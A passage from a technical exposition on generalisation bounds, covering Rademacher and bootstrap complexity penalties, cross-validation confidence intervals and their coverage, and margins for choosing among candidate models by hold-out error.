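G depends on the unknown risks, so one can't compute it. But replacing one example changes every R̂(f) by at most 1/n, and so changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ E[G] + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

In the running case the last term is 0.039, however large the class is. The size of the class matters only through E[G].

Symmetrisation bounds E[G] by something computable:

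1. Imagine a second sample Z₁′, …, Zₙ′ from the same distribution. R(f) is the expected average loss of f on it. The supremum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the supremum, so E[G] is at most the expected supremum of (1/n)·Σ(ℓ(f, Zᵢ′) − ℓ(f, Zᵢ)).
2. Swapping Zᵢ and Zᵢ′ reverses the sign of the i-th term but leaves the joint distribution unchanged. One can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ, which is 1 or −1 with probability ½ each.
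3. Split the sum into its two halves and take the supremum of each separately. Both have the same expectation, which gives a factor of 2.

The result is E[G] ≤ 2·E[Rad], where

Rad = E_σ[sup (1/n)·Σσᵢℓ(f, zᵢ)]

is the Rademacher complexity of the class on the sample. The expectation E_σ runs over the signs only, so anyone with the data can compute Rad or approximate it by simulation.

Bartlett and colleagues point out that, under the 0–1 loss, one can find the supremum for given signs by flipping the labels of the examples with σᵢ = 1 and minimising training error on the altered data. Each label flips with probability ½, so the altered labels are random. Rad is therefore ½ minus the average lowest training error that the class reaches on random labels.

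Rad also varies with the sample, and replacing one example changes 2·Rad by at most 2/n. The difference G − 2·Rad then changes by at most 3/n, and its mean is at most zero. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the difference gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ 2·Rad + 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The confidence term is therefore three times as large as before, because G contributes one part and the estimate contributes two. In the running example it is 0.116. Bartlett and colleagues bound the fluctuations of G and the estimate separately, which would double the failure probability, so keeping that probability fixed raises the term to 0.129.

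Simulating the signs adds little to the confidence term when one averages over many draws. With B independent draws, the 3 in the formula becomes √(9 + 16/B), because McDiarmid's inequality can treat the signs as further independent arguments. The confidence term is 0.194 for a single draw and 0.117 for 100.

### Bootstrap weights

Bootstrap resampling suggests another estimate of G, with the sample in the role of the population and a bootstrap sample in the role of the sample. If Wᵢ counts how often the bootstrap sample contains example i, the corresponding quantity is

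Boot = E_W[sup (1/n)·Σ(1 − Wᵢ)ℓ(f, zᵢ)].

The bootstrap penalty is the largest amount by which a model's error on the original sample exceeds its error on the bootstrap sample, averaged over bootstrap samples. *Model selection by bootstrap penalization for classification* (Fromont, 2007) proves tail bounds for this penalty and for versions that use other exchangeable weights, meaning non-negative random weights that add up to the sample size n and whose joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. One example is to give a random half of the examples weight 2 and the others weight 0.

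The signs of 1 − Wᵢ are not independent, so the symmetrisation argument fails. Fromont's proof uses the fact that the numbers Wᵢ − 1 add up to zero, which allows one to rewrite the sum as Σ(Wᵢ − 1)(R(f) − ℓ(f, Zᵢ)). Each term in it has expectation zero for fixed weights. Averaging over the omitted examples inside the supremum can only lower the result, and it removes their terms. Only the examples drawn more than once remain, with weights (Wᵢ − 1)₊, the positive part of Wᵢ − 1. Averaging over the weights lowers the result again and replaces each (Wᵢ − 1)₊ by its mean. Hence

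E[G] ≤ E[Boot]/E[(W₁ − 1)₊].

For Efron's weights, the average excess of W₁ above 1 is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, the probability that a bootstrap sample misses a given example. This is because W₁ has mean 1, so its average excess above 1 equals its average shortfall below 1, and the shortfall is 1 when the example is missing and 0 otherwise. The comparison constant is therefore 1/0.3677 = 2.72 at n = 1,000, and it tends to e as n grows. The confidence term is again 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), because replacing one example changes the rescaled Boot by at most 2/n.

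No smaller constant works in general. Take the class of all classifiers that store labels for finitely many points and predict 0 elsewhere, and suppose that x has a continuous distribution and every true label is 1. Every classifier in the class has risk 1, but one of them has stored the sample and has training error 0, so G = 1. For any bootstrap sample, some classifier is wrong on exactly the examples left out, so Boot is 0.368 and must be multiplied by 2.72 to reach G.

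Maillard and Saumard (2026), in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference*, credit Arlot's thesis *Rééchantillonnage et sélection de modèles* (2007) with a better constant for symmetric problems. If the deviations R(f) − ℓ(f, Z), taken jointly over the class, have the same distribution as their negatives, we can divide by E|W₁ − 1| instead, which is twice as large and so lowers the constant to 1.36. This doesn't help with classification, because a loss that equals 1 with probability R is symmetric about its mean only if R is 0, ½ or 1. It can help when estimating a mean from symmetric data.

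### Thresholds on a line

One can calculate Rad exactly for the classifiers that predict 1 above some threshold on a single continuous feature x. When the examples are sorted by x, each classifier predicts 1 for all examples from some position onwards. For given signs, the supremum is therefore the highest point of a random walk with steps of 1 or −1, apart from a term with mean zero. That maximum averages 24.7 over 1,000 steps, so Rad is 0.0247 for every sample of 1,000 examples and every labelling, and the best threshold gets about 47.5% of random labels wrong.

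Since Rad is constant here, only G fluctuates, and a single confidence term is enough. With probability at least 95%, every threshold classifier has risk at most its training error plus 0.049 + 0.039 = 0.088. If we did not know that Rad was constant, we would have to use the larger confidence term, and 0.088 would become 0.166.

With coin-flip labels, Boot is also about 0.025. Multiplying it by 2.72 and adding 0.116 gives 0.183.

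| Threshold classifiers, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 | Margin added to the error estimate | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| VC bound (two-sided) | 0.235 | 1,000 |
| Efron's weights, coin-flip labels | 0.183 | 1,000 |
| Random signs, general confidence term | 0.166 | 1,000 |
| Random signs, Rad known to be constant | 0.088 | 1,000 |
| Hold-out, 200 tested (Hoeffding, one-sided) | 0.087 | 800 |

At its best, the class bound is as tight as a hold-out test on 200 examples, and it leaves all the data for training. But its margin doesn't shrink when errors are rare. With a training error of 5%, the bound on the risk is 0.138, while ten errors on 200 hold-out examples give an exact binomial upper limit of 0.083.

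The comparison quickly becomes unfavourable for richer classes. If a classifier divides the range of a uniformly distributed feature into 64 equal pieces and chooses a label for each, Rad is about 0.10 and the margin with the general confidence term is 0.32.

### Sharper concentration for the bootstrap quantity

McDiarmid's inequality gives the same confidence term whether Boot is 0.02 or 0.3, even though averages of this kind vary less when they are small. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart showed in 2000 that the average is self-bounding when the weights are random signs, so its variance is at most a multiple of its mean. Fromont thought their inequality for self-bounding quantities was the right tool for sharpening bootstrap penalties, but could not apply it directly because bootstrap weights depend on one another.

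Maillard and Saumard supply the missing inequality. A function h of n examples is (a, b)-self-bounding if, for each i, there is a function hᵢ of the other examples such that

0 ≤ h − hᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ(h − hᵢ) ≤ a·h + b.

They prove that the supremum averaged over exchangeable weights, divided by κ(3 − 2/n), is (2, 0)-self-bounding for functions between −1 and 1. Here κ = E|W₁ − 1|, and the supremum is that of the plain sum, without the factor 1/n. To construct each hᵢ, they exchange the weight of example i with that of a randomly chosen example, which leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. For losses between 0 and 1, their theorem becomes

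Boot ≥ E[Boot] − √(6κ·ln(1/δ)·E[Boot]/n),

Boot ≤ E[Boot] + √(6κ·ln(1/δ)·E[Boot]/n) + 5κ·ln(1/δ)/(2n),

each with probability at least 1 − δ. The weights need only have a finite mean.

The class bound requires the lower limit, which guards against a value of Boot that is too small by chance. With Efron's weights, κ is 0.735, and the new limit is tighter than McDiarmid's when E[Boot] is below κ/12, or about 0.061. The thresholds meet this condition. The complete bound still does not improve at n = 1,000, because we must split the failure probability between G and Boot and then solve for the unknown E[Boot]. The margin is 0.190, compared with 0.183 for the earlier bound. With a million examples, the new margin is smaller, at 0.0039 compared with 0.0058.

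Their other main result holds the data fixed and asks how much the supremum varies with the weights, which determines how many resamples a simulation needs. For Efron's weights, known inequalities already answered this, since a bootstrap sample is an independent sample from the observed data. For a general vector w of fixed numbers that add up to zero and that one assigns to the examples in random order, results without an extra logarithmic factor had existed only when w takes two values. Maillard and Saumard prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the supremum of the sum exceeds its mean by no more than

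9·min{(b − a)·√v, ‖w‖}·√(ln(1/δ)),

where a and b are the smallest and largest entries of w, ‖w‖ is its length, and v is the largest sum of squared deviations of any function in the class from its sample mean. The functions again lie between −1 and 1.

The constant 9 is large. For a random split into two halves, with weights 1 and −1, the ‖w‖ part of the formula allows the value from one split to exceed its mean by 0.246 when n = 1,000 and losses lie between 0 and 1. For thresholds, the mean is only about 0.025. The authors expect the constant can be improved.

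### Penalties for choosing between classes

The same quantities can serve as penalties when there are several classes F₁, F₂, … to choose from. One finds the model with the lowest training error in each class, adds a penalty for the richness of the class to that error, and keeps the model with the lowest total. Koltchinskii, and independently Bartlett and colleagues, proposed Rademacher complexity as the penalty.

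Bartlett and colleagues use the penalty 2·Rad_k + 3·√(ln k/n) for the k-th class and prove that the selected model f̂ satisfies

E[R(f̂)] ≤ min over k of {lowest risk in F_k + E[2·Rad_k] + 3·√(ln k/n)} + 2.77/√n.

Such a result is called an oracle inequality, because it compares the selected model with what one could achieve if an oracle revealed the best class. The last term is 0.088 in the running case. They also analyse a penalty that is easier to compute, the maximal discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a classifier's error on the first half of the data and on the second half. It requires only one extra minimisation, with the labels of the first half flipped, but the last term rises to 0.149.

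Fromont proves an oracle inequality of the same form for bootstrap weights. The penalty is the rescaled Boot plus 3·√(x_k/(2n)), where the numbers x_k ≥ 0 determine how the failure probability is divided among the classes. If the terms e^(−x_k) sum to 1, the inequality's last term is 0.059. For classes of finite VC dimension d, these penalties give an excess risk of order √(d/n), which no method can improve by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Older penalties based directly on the VC dimension had an extra factor of √(ln n).

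A union bound gives a tail bound for the selected model. With 20 classes, the confidence term rises from 0.116 to 0.164, and the risk is at most the sum of the training error, the rescaled complexity of the chosen class, and 0.164.

People use smaller penalties than the proofs require. In simulations on a feature with 256 possible values, Fromont dropped the confidence term and replaced the constants 2 and 2.72 with 1, which experiments suggested was close to the true factor. The target had either 4 or 64 pieces, with noisy labels. Random signs and Efron's weights slightly underestimated the average largest gap, while weights based on a gamma distribution overestimated it. Although the theory gave no reason to prefer any of these weights, the gamma weights chose better models for the 4-piece target, and random signs did better for the 64-piece one up to about 1,500 examples.

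*Model selection by resampling penalization* (Arlot, 2009) estimates the gap at the fitted model instead of the largest gap in the class. With Efron's weights, the estimate is the optimism correction up to a scaling constant, and other exchangeable weights work in the same way. Arlot proves an oracle inequality for least-squares regression with piecewise constant functions, in which the selected model's excess loss is at most the smallest available excess loss times a factor close to 1, plus a small remainder. The inequality holds even if the noise level varies with x. In simulations, the method usually chose better models than k-fold cross-validation, especially when the noise was strong.

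But an oracle inequality for selection does not bound the selected model's risk by a number that can be computed from the data. This penalty also cannot work for every learner without rescaling, because the optimism correction is far too small for the nearest-neighbour rule when the labels are coin flips.

### What the class bounds cost

Every draw of signs or weights requires finding the supremum over the whole class. Under the 0–1 loss this means minimising training error on altered labels, which is computationally hard for many classes. With Efron's weights, one flips the labels of the omitted examples, ignores the examples drawn once, and gives the others weight Wᵢ − 1. Fromont solved this minimisation exactly for piecewise constant classifiers with an efficient algorithm, and used 100 resamples for each penalty.

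An optimiser that stops short of the supremum underestimates the complexity, which invalidates the bound. Bartlett and colleagues note, however, that the theorem still applies to a subset of the class if the algorithm minimises training error exactly over that subset and the penalty is computed over the same subset.

The worst-case view also does not account for how easy a problem is. When the probability of a positive label stays well away from ½ everywhere, the excess risk of an ERM can fall almost as fast as d/n, while a penalty based on the largest gap in the class still falls only like √(d/n). That gap is taken over every model in the class, including poor classifiers that no sensible learner would select. Local Rademacher complexities restrict the supremum to models with low risk, but Arlot considers them computationally intractable and notes that their constants are huge and sometimes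 unknown. One version of Bartlett and colleagues' oracle inequality has a remainder of 13,096/n, which makes it uninformative below about 13,000 examples. Bousquet advises against using bounds of this type to predict a model's error, and values them for identifying the quantities that affect learning.

If a class can fit any labels on the sample, Rad is ½ and the upper limit on the risk is at least the training error plus 1. The lookup tables are such a class, and so is the set of all classifiers that the nearest-neighbour rule can produce. More data does not help while the class can still fit every labelling. But leave-one-out has a proved margin of 0.35 for the nearest-neighbour rule at n = 1,000, because that proof depends on how the rule changes when an example is removed, not on how many labellings it can fit.

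## Confidence intervals used in practice and how often they cover

Practitioners who report a margin for a cross-validated error rarely use a tail bound. They usually take the n losses from the test folds, compute their standard deviation s, and report

cross-validation estimate ± 1.96·s/√n,

the textbook 95% interval for a mean of independent observations. Under the 0–1 loss, s² is the estimated error rate times one minus itself. With an error of 30% and n = 1,000 the half-width is 1.96·√(0.21/1,000) = 0.028, compared with 0.136 for the ten-fold bound that holds for any learner. Most of that difference comes from treating the 1,000 losses as independent, since Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.043 if they were.

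Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, used a concentration inequality of Celisse and Guedj to compute confidence intervals for ridge regression. Even with standardised features, the narrowest of these was 91 times as wide as the widest from the normal approximation.

### Two central limit theorems

The losses in cross-validation are dependent, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not justify the interval. Bayle and colleagues prove one that does, for the average risk of the fold models. Let h(z) be the loss at the point z averaged over all training sets of size n − m, and let σ² be the variance of h(Z). Their theorem states that

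√n·(cross-validation estimate − average risk of the fold models)/σ

approaches a standard normal distribution as n grows, for any number of folds, including k = n.

The proof compares two quantities at each test point. One is the fold model's loss minus that model's risk, and the other is h(z) minus its mean. If the two are close enough, the error of the cross-validation estimate is nearly an average of n independent terms, and the ordinary theorem applies to those. Loss stability γ, in Kumar and colleagues' sense, controls how close they are. After multiplication by √n, the part of the error that the independent terms do not capture has variance at most

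(3/2)·n·(1 − 1/k)·γ.

This must be small compared with σ², so γ has to shrink faster than σ²/n.

In the running case with ten folds, suppose that σ² is about 0.21. If replacing an example never changes the loss by more than 1/n, the uncaptured variance is at most 0.0014, which is negligible. If replacing an example changes the 0–1 loss with probability 1/n, the upper bound on the uncaptured variance is 1.35, over six times σ², which is too large to be useful. With a fixed number of folds, a weaker condition is enough: the trained model's loss at a random point must converge, apart from a constant shift, to a fixed function of that point as n grows. A linear classifier whose boundary converges meets this condition, even though its labels near the boundary can flip.

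Bayle and colleagues give two estimators of σ². One averages the sample variances of the losses within the folds. The other, the s² of the textbook interval, uses the squared deviations of all n losses from the overall estimate and also works for leave-one-out. Both converge to σ² under conditions close to those of the theorem.

Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, prove central limit theorems for two targets. Their result for the average risk of the fold models needs stronger conditions than the one above. The other result concerns the algorithm risk μ(n − m), for which the limiting variance has three parts:

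σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρ.

Here σ₁² is the variance of a test loss given the model, σ₂² is n times the variance of the model's risk over training sets, and ρ measures how an example's effect as a test point varies with its effect as a training point. The textbook interval uses only an estimate of σ₁², so it is too narrow for the algorithm risk when σ₂² + 2ρ is positive and too wide when that sum is negative.

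The sign of ρ depends on the learner and the data. When a parametric model minimises the same smooth loss that the test uses, σ₂² and ρ vanish and the textbook formula is right in the limit. For ridge regression tested by squared error, ρ is generally negative. In one example, two-fold cross-validation reduced the variance by a factor of 3.4 compared with a hold-out test on half the data, whereas two independent folds would only have halved it. For a linear discriminant, the reduction was by a factor of 1.6 under one distribution and 2.4 under another.

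The theorem for the algorithm risk requires that replacing one training example change the loss by much less than 1/√n in root mean square. It also limits second-order changes, which measure how much the effect of replacing one example depends on another. Luo and Barber found that nearly all training sets give models of the same risk in the range set by the first condition, so the theorem does not conflict with their impossibility result. Lei weakens several technical conditions in both theorems and identifies a condition under which the two targets are interchangeable.

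Austern and Zhou estimate the three-part variance by cross-validating on half the data, replacing one example with one from the other half, and cross-validating again. They repeat this for every example in the first half. The squared changes in the cross-validation estimate, summed and multiplied by n/2, converge to the variance. With n = 1,000 and ten folds, this takes 5,010 training runs, though ridge regression has a shortcut. In their ridge simulation, the 95% interval covered the algorithm risk 92.9% of the time at n = 20 and between 94.6% and 95.5% from n = 40 to n = 800.

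### What the limit leaves open at n = 1,000

Neither theorem gives a coverage guarantee at a particular n, such as "at least 93% at n = 1,000". Austern and Zhou bound the distance to the normal distribution at finite n, but their bound contains an unspecified constant and stability terms that depend on the unknown data distribution.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, express the variance exactly at every n as a finite series. The first term contains the same three parts as Austern and Zhou's limit, and later terms come from the joint effects of two or more examples. No term is negative, so the first-order variance never exceeds the true variance, and at small n it may be much smaller.

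The coverage shortfall can also persist as the sample grows, as it does for the majority classifier on coin-flip labels. Each fold model predicts 0 or 1 with probability about one half each, whatever the sample size, so its loss at a given point does not converge and the theorem does not apply. At n = 1,000, the textbook interval has half-width 0.031, based on a variance of 0.00025, but the ten-fold estimate has a mean squared error of 0.00060. The interval therefore contains the true risk of 0.5 on only about 80% of samples. More data does not improve coverage, because the variance used in the interval and the mean squared error both fall like 1/n.

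The single-nearest-neighbour rule is another doubtful case. Bayle and colleagues count it as stable enough. But when labels are noisy, replacing one training example changes the rule's 0–1 loss with probability of order 1/n, which does not satisfy their condition on γ.

### Why the variance is hard to estimate

Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of the cross-validation estimate's variance computed directly from the n losses is unbiased for every distribution, so these conditions cannot be avoided by using an estimator with that property.

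If the learner ignores the order of its examples, symmetry leaves only three different numbers among the variances and covariances of the losses. Every loss has the same variance v. Any two losses in the same fold have the same covariance c₁, because one model produced both. Any two losses in different folds have the same covariance c₂, because their models share training data and each model trained on the other's test example. Adding up all the pairs gives

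Var(cross-validation estimate) = v/n + ((m − 1)/n)·c₁ + ((n − m)/n)·c₂.

The textbook formula keeps only the first term. In the running case with ten folds, the coefficient of v is 0.001 and the coefficient of c₂ is 0.9, so a correlation of 0.001 between losses in different folds raises the variance by 90%. With that correlation, a nominal 95% interval for the algorithm risk μ(900) covers it about 84% of the time if c₁ is zero and the estimate is roughly normal.

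The impossibility proof first shows that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of two losses. Let μ be the mean loss. The expected product of a loss with itself is v + μ². The expected product of two different losses is c₁ + μ² if they are in the same fold and c₂ + μ² if they are in different folds. To match the variance formula, the total weights on these three kinds of product must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the estimator's expectation exceeds the variance by μ².

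The theorem covers only estimators that use the losses from a single cross-validation run, so it does not apply to Austern and Zhou's estimator, which also uses new training runs. The theorem is consistent with Bayle and colleagues' result, which requires their estimators to be accurate only in the limit and only for stable learners.

Nadeau and Bengio had proposed a practical correction for repeated random splits. With J splits, the usual formula divides the sample variance of the J estimates by J, as if the splits were independent. It therefore tends to zero as J grows, although the data stay the same. Nadeau and Bengio assume that the estimates from any two splits have a correlation equal to the fraction of the data tested, which leads to

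Var ≈ (1/J + test size/training size) × sample variance of the J estimates.

With 50 splits that each test 100 of the 1,000 examples, the factor is 0.131 instead of 0.02. If the error is 30% and the model hardly changes between splits, the interval's half-width rises from 0.012 to 0.032. The corrected variance is exactly right on average for a learner that always returns the same model, but for other learners the assumed correlation is a guess.

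That interval is slightly wider than the ten-fold one because random splitting tests some examples more often than others. O'Connell and Speiser separate this split noise from the variation due to the sample. With 50 splits, it adds 18% to the variance that comes from testing. Ten-fold cross-validation tests every example exactly once, so it adds nothing to that part of the variance, and it takes a fifth as many training runs.

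### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues want an interval for the risk of the full-sample model. They show that the textbook interval can miss two to three times as often as it should, as it did in their simulation with 90 examples, because it ignores the correlation between folds. Their alternative, nested cross-validation, estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation by running it on smaller data sets where an independent check is available. With ten folds it works as follows:

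1. Set one fold aside, cross-validate on the other nine, and call the resulting estimate u.
2. Train a model on all nine folds, test it on the fold set aside, and call its average loss w.
3. Compute (u − w)² and subtract the estimated sampling variance of w.
4. Average the result over the ten folds and over many random partitions.

Given the nine folds, w is an unbiased estimate of the risk of the model trained on them. The expectation of (u − w)² is therefore the mean squared error of u as an estimate of that risk, plus the sampling variance of w. Subtracting this variance leaves the mean squared error, which includes any effect of correlation between folds. The interval uses the square root of this error in place of s/√n. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022), which extends the method to survival data, explains that one then multiplies the root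 by √((k − 1)/k), because the estimate refers to a sample with one fold fewer, and also corrects for bias.

In simulations by Bates and colleagues, their method's intervals had coverage near the nominal level even where the textbook interval failed. The identity behind the method is exact, but it does not guarantee coverage, and the estimated mean squared error is noisy.

The method also needs many training runs. Each partition into ten folds requires ten models trained without one fold and 45 trained without two, so 200 partitions take 11,000 runs. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this problem for one family of learners.

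### Coverage on real data

Bayle and colleagues tested their interval on two large data sets, simulated particle collisions and flight delays. They drew 500 training sets at each of several sizes from 700 to 11,000 and used the rest of the data to approximate the true risk. The learners were random forests, neural networks and penalised linear or logistic regression. Coverage was near 95% even at the smallest size for all methods except repeated random splits without Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which covered too rarely in every case. The interval from the central limit theorem was the narrowest.

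The experimental settings were chosen to be stable, with strong penalties and shallow trees. With a weaker penalty on the neural network and deeper trees, intervals for a single algorithm's risk still covered well, but tests of the difference between two algorithms gave too many false positives. The difference in losses has a smaller variance than a single algorithm's loss, so the same instability affects the tests more.

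These results look better than Bates and colleagues' partly because the samples are larger and the learners more stable. The target is also easier, because an interval for the average risk of the fold models need not allow for the difference between that average and the risk of the full-sample model. In a broader benchmark, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 interval methods on tabular regression and classification problems with eight loss functions. They judged each method by its coverage, width and running time, and recommended a subset.

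### Bootstrap intervals for a fixed model

For a fixed model with a separate test set, the simplest bootstrap interval is the percentile interval. It is computed by resampling the test losses many times, averaging each resample, and taking the range of the middle 95% of these averages. It requires no formula for the standard error, so people use it for measures that are not simple averages.

If the model makes no mistakes on the test set, no resample contains a mistake either, so the percentile interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the test set has 20 examples or 200. The textbook interval is also 0 to 0. A model with a true error rate of 1% makes no errors on 200 examples with probability 0.134, so both intervals miss the true rate at least 13.4% of the time. Using more resamples or a more refined bootstrap interval does not help, because the resamples are still drawn from the same 200 zeros.

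Those refinements make coverage approach its nominal level faster. He, Lam and Yan (2026), in *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap*, summarise the known rates for well-behaved statistics. The coverage error of a basic two-sided interval is of order 1/n. Symmetric intervals that divide each resampled deviation by its own standard error reduce this to 1/n². Without a formula for that standard error, one has to estimate it by bootstrapping each bootstrap sample. They show that about five inner resamples are enough for the 1/n² rate. These rates leave out the constants, so they do not determine the coverage at n = 1,000.

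Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove a finite-sample bound. With suitably chosen cut-offs, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval covers with probability at least 0.95 − Δ, where Δ reflects how far the bootstrap distribution of the estimation error is from the true one. As few as 39 resamples are enough for a two-sided interval. However, Δ depends on the unknown distribution and can be large for a nearly perfect classifier.

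Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured how often confidence intervals cover the true proportion correct when researchers check a classifier or language model against hand-labelled texts. The simulations used between 10 and 250 labelled cases and true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95. With fewer than 50 cases and high proportions, the textbook interval often covered less than 90% of the time and sometimes 60% or less. The percentile bootstrap was similarly erratic. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval always covered at least 95% of the time, and two simple approximations, the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, came close to 95% or exceeded it.

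Anglin also proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. For 200 tests without an error, this gives an upper limit of about 1.5% instead of 0. The repair is most useful for the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are right, and has no exact interval. For F1, the repair adds an artificial example for each combination of true and predicted label. When 10% of the texts were positive and the sample had 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90%, while the repaired version's was almost always at 95%.

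Rare classes also reduce the effective sample size. When recall (the share of true cases found) is about 0.9, estimating it to within 0.05 takes roughly 140 positive examples. If one text in ten is positive, that requires about 1,400 labelled texts, more than the running case has.

Both these intervals and the tail bounds assume that texts are independent, which may not hold when several are by the same person. If the correlation within a person is 0.1 and each person contributes 30 texts, the variance of the average is 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9 times as large as for independent texts, so 600 texts from 20 people give an average about as precise as 154 independent texts would. In Anglin's simulation of roughly this case, intervals from resampling whole people covered the true value 91.7% of the time, even with the artificial examples. Resampling people and then texts within each person raised coverage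 to 94.7%.

### Intervals after optimism correction

A bootstrap interval can also fail because it targets the wrong quantity. Takano and colleagues study intervals for models trained on the full sample and assessed with the optimism correction. The two-stage bootstrap, an existing method, repeats the whole correction inside each bootstrap sample and reports the middle 95% of the corrected values. Takano and colleagues prove that the spread of these values matches the error in estimating the algorithm risk, but users usually want the performance of the model they have.

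For each bootstrap sample, the nested error bootstrap computes the corrected estimate and subtracts the bootstrap model's performance on the original data. It then uses the distribution of these differences to form the interval. With 1,000 outer and 100 inner resamples, this takes over 100,000 training runs. A faster version reuses the original correction instead of running the inner resamples, but its intervals can be too narrow when there are few events per predictor.

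For the Brier loss and similar measures, the choice between the methods matters mainly in small samples. It matters much more for the calibration slope, which compares predicted with actual risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Unpenalised logistic regression always has a slope of exactly 1 on its own training data. The corrected estimate therefore varies very little from sample to sample, although the fitted model's slope in the population varies considerably.

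In simulations with 40 events per predictor, the two-stage interval contained the fitted model's true slope only about 15–20% of the time, and its coverage generally fell as the sample grew. Nested error bootstrap intervals for the slope and a related intercept contained the true values 93.3% to 95.5% of the time. On data from 2,188 heart-attack patients with 17 predictors, the two-stage interval for the slope was 0.88 to 0.92, which seems to rule out good calibration, while the nested error interval was 0.76 to 1.05.

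### The methods compared

The table uses an error of 30%, n = 1,000 and a 95% confidence level. The half-widths for methods without a finite-sample guarantee assume a learner that returns nearly the same model from every training set, which is the most favourable case for those methods.

| Method | Target | Main assumption | Guarantee | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out, 200 tested, Hoeffding | risk of the model trained on 800 | independent examples | finite-sample | 0.096 |
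| Hold-out, 200 tested, Clopper–Pearson | risk of the model trained on 800 | independent examples, 0–1 loss | finite-sample | 0.066 |
| Hold-out, 200 tested, percentile bootstrap | risk of the model trained on 800 | enough errors in the test set | asymptotic | 0.064 |
| Ten-fold, bound for any learner | average risk of the fold models | independent examples | finite-sample | 0.136 |
| Leave-one-out, McDiarmid | risk of the full-sample model | uniform stability of 1/n | finite-sample | 0.130 |
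| Ten-fold, Bayle and colleagues | average risk of the fold models | loss stability, or losses that settle down | asymptotic | 0.028 |
| Ten-fold, Austern and Zhou | algorithm risk μ(900) | first- and second-order stability | asymptotic | 0.028 |
| 50 random splits, Nadeau and Bengio | algorithm risk μ(900) | correlation of 0.1 between splits | none proved | 0.032 |
| Nested cross-validation | risk of the full-sample model | error roughly normal | simulations only | 0.028 |
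| Nested error bootstrap | performance of the full-sample model | few predictors, smooth performance measure | asymptotic | 0.028 |

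## What is guaranteed when a model is chosen by its resampled error

The tail bounds and intervals so far apply to a single learner fixed before anyone sees its estimated error. Suppose instead that we train 100 classifiers on 800 of the 1,000 examples, test them all on the other 200, and keep the one with the fewest errors. Hoeffding's inequality with t = 0.096 holds for each classifier on its own, but it may not hold for the winner, because the test examples determine which classifier wins.

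For example, suppose the labels are coin flips and each candidate copies a different yes/no feature, which is also a coin flip. Every candidate then has risk 0.5. Any one candidate's test error is more than 0.096 below 0.5 with probability about 0.3%, but the lowest of the 100 test errors is that low with probability about 25%.

### A margin for every candidate at once

The union bound repairs this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. For M candidates with risks Rⱼ and hold-out estimates R̂ⱼ, Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives

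P(|R̂ⱼ − Rⱼ| ≥ t for some j) ≤ 2M·exp(−2mt²),

and the half-width becomes

t = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2m)).

With 200 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin t grows from 0.096 for one candidate to 0.144 for 100 and 0.209 for a million. The margin holds for all candidates at once, so it applies to whichever one we pick, however we pick it, as long as the list of candidates was complete before the test.

The same correction works for the exact binomial limit, with δ/M in place of δ. If the best of 100 classifiers makes no errors on 200 test cases, the upper limit on its error rate is 3.7%, compared with 1.5% for a single classifier with the same result.

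The list of candidates can even be infinite if later ones get wider margins. Bartlett and colleagues add √(ln j/m) to the test error of the j-th candidate and select the candidate with the lowest sum. With probability at least 95%, its risk is at most that sum plus 0.096. The total margin is 0.096 for the first candidate and 0.248 for the hundredth, so the bound is likely to be tighter if the most promising candidates come first.

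### The winner's risk and the best candidate's risk

A bound on the winner's own risk can be reported as a number. If the winner among 100 candidates has a hold-out error of 0.20, its risk is at most 0.34 with probability at least 95%. An oracle inequality gives no such number. It guarantees only that the winner is not much worse than the best candidate, which may itself be poor.

For hold-out, the oracle inequality takes one line. Let f̂ be the winner and f* the candidate with the lowest risk, and suppose that every estimate is within t of its risk. Then

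R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + t ≤ R̂(f*) + t ≤ R(f*) + 2t.

The middle step holds because the winner has the lowest estimate. With 100 candidates, the winner's risk is therefore within 0.288 of the lowest risk. This bound drops to 0.276 if we count only the errors that matter, which are overestimates for f* and underestimates for the other candidates. The average excess is at most √(ln M/(2m)) = 0.107.

Splitting the test set can tighten one of the two guarantees but loosen the other. If we choose the winner on 100 of the test examples and assess it on the other 100, the assessment involves only one model, and the margin on its risk falls from 0.144 to 0.136. At δ = 0.05, splitting the test set in half gives a tighter two-sided Hoeffding margin whenever there are more than 40 candidates. But choosing on fewer examples is less reliable, and the limit on the winner's excess risk over the best candidate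 rises from 0.276 to 0.39.

### Faster rates when labels are not too noisy

The excess of 2t shrinks only like 1/√m. A faster rate is possible because selection depends on differences between losses, and two good classifiers often make the same predictions.

Suppose that at every x the more probable label has probability at least 0.9, and that one candidate, f°, always predicts that label. Wherever another classifier disagrees with f°, its probability of error is higher by at least 0.8. A classifier whose risk exceeds that of f° by e can therefore disagree with f° on at most a fraction e/0.8 of examples, and the difference between their losses has variance at most e/0.8. Bennett's inequality and a union bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's excess risk satisfies

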